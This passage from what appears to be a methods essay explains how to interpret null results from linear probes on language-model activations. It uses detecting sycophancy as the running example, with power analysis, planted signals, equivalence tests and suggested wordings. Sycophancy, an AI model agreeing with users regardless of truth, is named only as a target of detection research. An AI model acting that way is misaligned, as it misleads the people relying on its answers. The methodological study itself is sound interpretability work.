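The answer also depends on the examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for demographic information on sentences of which only a share α mentioned a demographic group. If the mentions are perfectly separable and the other sentences carry no information about the label, the best possible AUROC in their model is

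0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

The highest AUROC a probe can reach is 1 if every sentence mentions a group, 0.755 if 30% do and 0.595 if 10% do. A non-linear probe can't do better, because the remaining sentences contain nothing to detect. The same limit of 0.595 would apply to a sycophancy dataset in which only a tenth of the replies in each class showed any difference. An AUROC of 0.59 on that dataset could therefore reflect a very clear signal in a few replies.

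*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) roughly estimates the smallest effect a test would detect with 80% power by multiplying the standard error by 2.8. The smallest detectable AUROC is about 0.66 with 50 examples per class and about 0.55 with 500. These figures are optimistic if the probe has too little training data to find the right direction.

### Positive controls and planted signals

As a positive control for a sycophancy probe, researchers could train a probe on the same replies, tokens and layers to predict whether the reply agrees with the user. If that probe also fails, the failure to detect sycophancy is little evidence that the representation is absent. The control should also be reasonably hard, because a probe that can tell English from French may still miss the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement.

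Researchers can measure the power of the whole procedure by planting a signal. They shuffle the labels to break their link with any real signal, then add a small multiple of a random direction to the hidden states now labelled sycophantic. If scores along that direction are normally distributed, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations creates a signal with an ideal AUROC of 0.60. Researchers then run the full analysis, including training and the choice of layer, and repeat this many times. The share of runs that detect the planted signal is the power at that strength.

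Running the test on data with no planted signal shows whether its false-positive rate is really 5%. Hai and Li tested pure noise and found that cross-validation made the AUROC vary 20–31% more than the usual formula predicts. When they treated five reruns on the same data as independent, the test gave false positives in 22–37% of cases. The same mistake undermines claims of absence, because it makes the confidence interval too narrow and so excludes signals that the data don't rule out.

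Recovering a planted direction doesn't show that the analysis would detect every kind of encoding, so researchers should also vary the tokens, layers and probe types, and allow for the causes of failure described earlier. A wider search for a small signal needs more data. With 50 examples per class, a test at a single layer chosen in advance has 75% power to detect a signal with an AUROC of 0.65. If researchers search 32 independent layers and raise the AUROC threshold to 0.67 to compensate, the power to detect a signal of that size at only one of them falls to about 40%.

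### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test assumes that the AUROC is 0.5 and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test assumes that the AUROC differs from 0.5 by at least some margin δ and looks for evidence that the difference is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

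0.5 − δ < lower limit and upper limit < 0.5 + δ

The AUROC of 0.54 on 500 examples per class has a 90% interval of 0.51 to 0.57. The result is significantly above chance, but the whole interval is within 0.10 of 0.50, so it is also equivalent to chance at that margin. It is not equivalent at a margin of 0.05. With 50 examples per class, the interval is 0.44 to 0.64, so the equivalence test fails at both margins.

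Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If the true AUROC is exactly 0.5, a test with a margin of 0.10 needs about 143 examples per class to establish equivalence 80% of the time. A margin of 0.05, which *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used, needs about 570. With 50 per class, a test with a margin of 0.10 would succeed about 6% of the time.

Researchers have to fix the equivalence margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can always find one wide enough to declare equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derived its margins from the data, so it rightly reports only which effects the data exclude and does not declare equivalence. It calls a result inconclusive when the margin is too wide to defend as negligible.

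Gupta and colleagues applied similar rules to the effect of moving the formatting instruction in their sycophancy benchmark. With 196 items for Qwen3-4B's free-form replies, they could bound the effect within 4.5 percentage points of zero, the margin they had set in advance. They call this a confirmed null. For the same model's multiple-choice answers, the bound was 15.2 points, and they call the result unresolved. They also report Bayes factors, which multiply the odds just as the factor for a null result does. The Bayes factor for the free-form replies was 11.89 in favour of no effect, which would raise the probability of no effect from 50% to 92%.

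### A tight null result with the information present

Even a precise null result applies only to the method that produced it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 paired trials, the models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007. An equivalence test bounded the difference from chance below 0.0015.

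Ferrara also ran two checks. In the first, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on this task classified all 200 test runs correctly, which showed that the procedure could register a correct report. In the second, linear probes on the activations detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was present even though the models' answers didn't convey it.

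Part of the precision probably comes from models giving the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B's answer never varied, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 with no sampling error. If the scores had all been different and independent, the tightest possible bound would have been about 0.007. Qwen's stated confidence did vary and distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. A sycophancy probe that gives nearly every reply the same score could produce a similarly tight null result, so researchers should check the spread of the scores before relying on the interval.

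### Interventions after a null result

If a probe fails, steering can still show that the hidden states contain something useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict which hidden states from written-out reasoning would restore the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. On questions about causal judgement, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of only 0.52. Yet steering with directions computed from the same hidden states raised the model's accuracy to 86%, higher than with written-out reasoning. The directions need not represent the label the probe was trained to predict, but the probe's AUROC alone would not have revealed them.

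If researchers remove a probe's direction and the model remains just as sycophantic, the model may not use that information, or it may hold a copy of it along another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. If the new probe succeeds, the removal was incomplete. Even if it fails, a non-linear copy may remain, so the conclusion should cover only the kind of information the researchers removed.

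### A search for the path not taken

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how several of these problems can arise in one project. Sion tested whether a model's hidden states represent the course of action it rejects. Each puzzle gave the model, Gemma-4-31B-it, rules describing two branches that led through several states to rewards, and the model had to choose branch A or B. The probe's task was to identify, just before the model answered, which of six candidates was the second state on the rejected branch.

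The two puzzles in each pair had the same right choice but different rejected branches, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe got both right. Guessing would succeed on 1 in 36 pairs, or 2.8%. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and ran the test once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice.

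Follow-up work on other data found a fault in the probe, which weakens this result as evidence of absence. The probe matched the hidden state against a vector for each candidate label, computed from the label out of context. With these vectors, it couldn't reliably identify even states that appeared explicitly in the prompt. Simple linear probes could read the model's choice from its hidden states with 97–100% accuracy, so the activations themselves were readable.

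Sion then tried vectors from the positions where the labels appeared in the prompt, and paired accuracy rose to 0.688. But the puzzles had only two states at the second step, one on each branch. A probe that recognised the state on the chosen branch could find the other by elimination, and a control that did this scored 0.818. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the representation is present, just as the original failure didn't establish that it was absent.

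In the repaired design, the rejected branch forked into a path to a reward and a dead end, and the two puzzles in a pair swapped them. The candidate vectors were identical in both puzzles, so a probe that used only those vectors and the model's choice couldn't exceed 0.50. An initial run gave 0.479. The positive control, identifying the first state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates, reached only 0.399. Sion had required 0.80 and called the run inconclusive.

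The control reached 0.886 with more data and a layer selected only by its performance on the control. The probe also identified how the chosen branch continued, with 0.756 accuracy, but its accuracy for the rejected branch was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18).

This negative result is meaningful because the test would probably have detected the rejected path if it had been as readable as the chosen one, although the two accuracies come from somewhat different sets of puzzles. Sion still does not conclude that the model has no representation of the rejected path, since the probe had only one architecture and read only one position. When the swapped rules came before the candidate labels instead of after them, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 0.703. The candidate vectors could differ in that arrangement, but a decoder that used them alone scored only 0.445, so the hidden state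 before the answer probably contributed some information.

Sion also decided against a final test on about 600 new families of puzzles. If the true accuracy was about 0.52, the test's power would have been only about 0.35. With the project's 2.5% false-positive rate, a null result would have multiplied the odds of absence by 0.975/0.65 = 1.5, raising the probability of absence from 50% to 60% if the odds were even beforehand.

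### Wording a null result

A null result applies only to the model, location, comparison and dataset tested, so a report should name these and give the smallest signal the test could have detected. None of the evidence discussed here would justify writing that a model has no representation of sycophancy, because that claim covers every kind of sycophancy and every form of encoding. The table gives wordings for a comparison of sycophantic with genuine agreement, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

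| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The positive control failed, or the power was low | "The test was inconclusive." |
| The AUROC was not significantly different from 0.5, and nobody measured the power | "This probe did not detect a difference in these replies." |
| The controls passed, and the 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.65 | "On data like these, this probe's AUROC is unlikely to exceed 0.65." |
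| The controls passed, and the 90% interval lay within a margin of 0.05 set in advance | "On data like these, this probe's AUROC is within 0.05 of chance." |
| Several types of linear probe gave null results at every layer and relevant token, and the analysis reliably found planted signals of 0.60 | "We found no linearly decodable difference in Llama-3.1-8B on these arithmetic questions, and would probably have detected one with an AUROC of 0.60." |
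| In addition, non-linear probes found nothing, and interventions that worked on a known signal had no selective effect on sycophancy | "We also found no evidence that the model represents or uses this difference in another form on these questions." |
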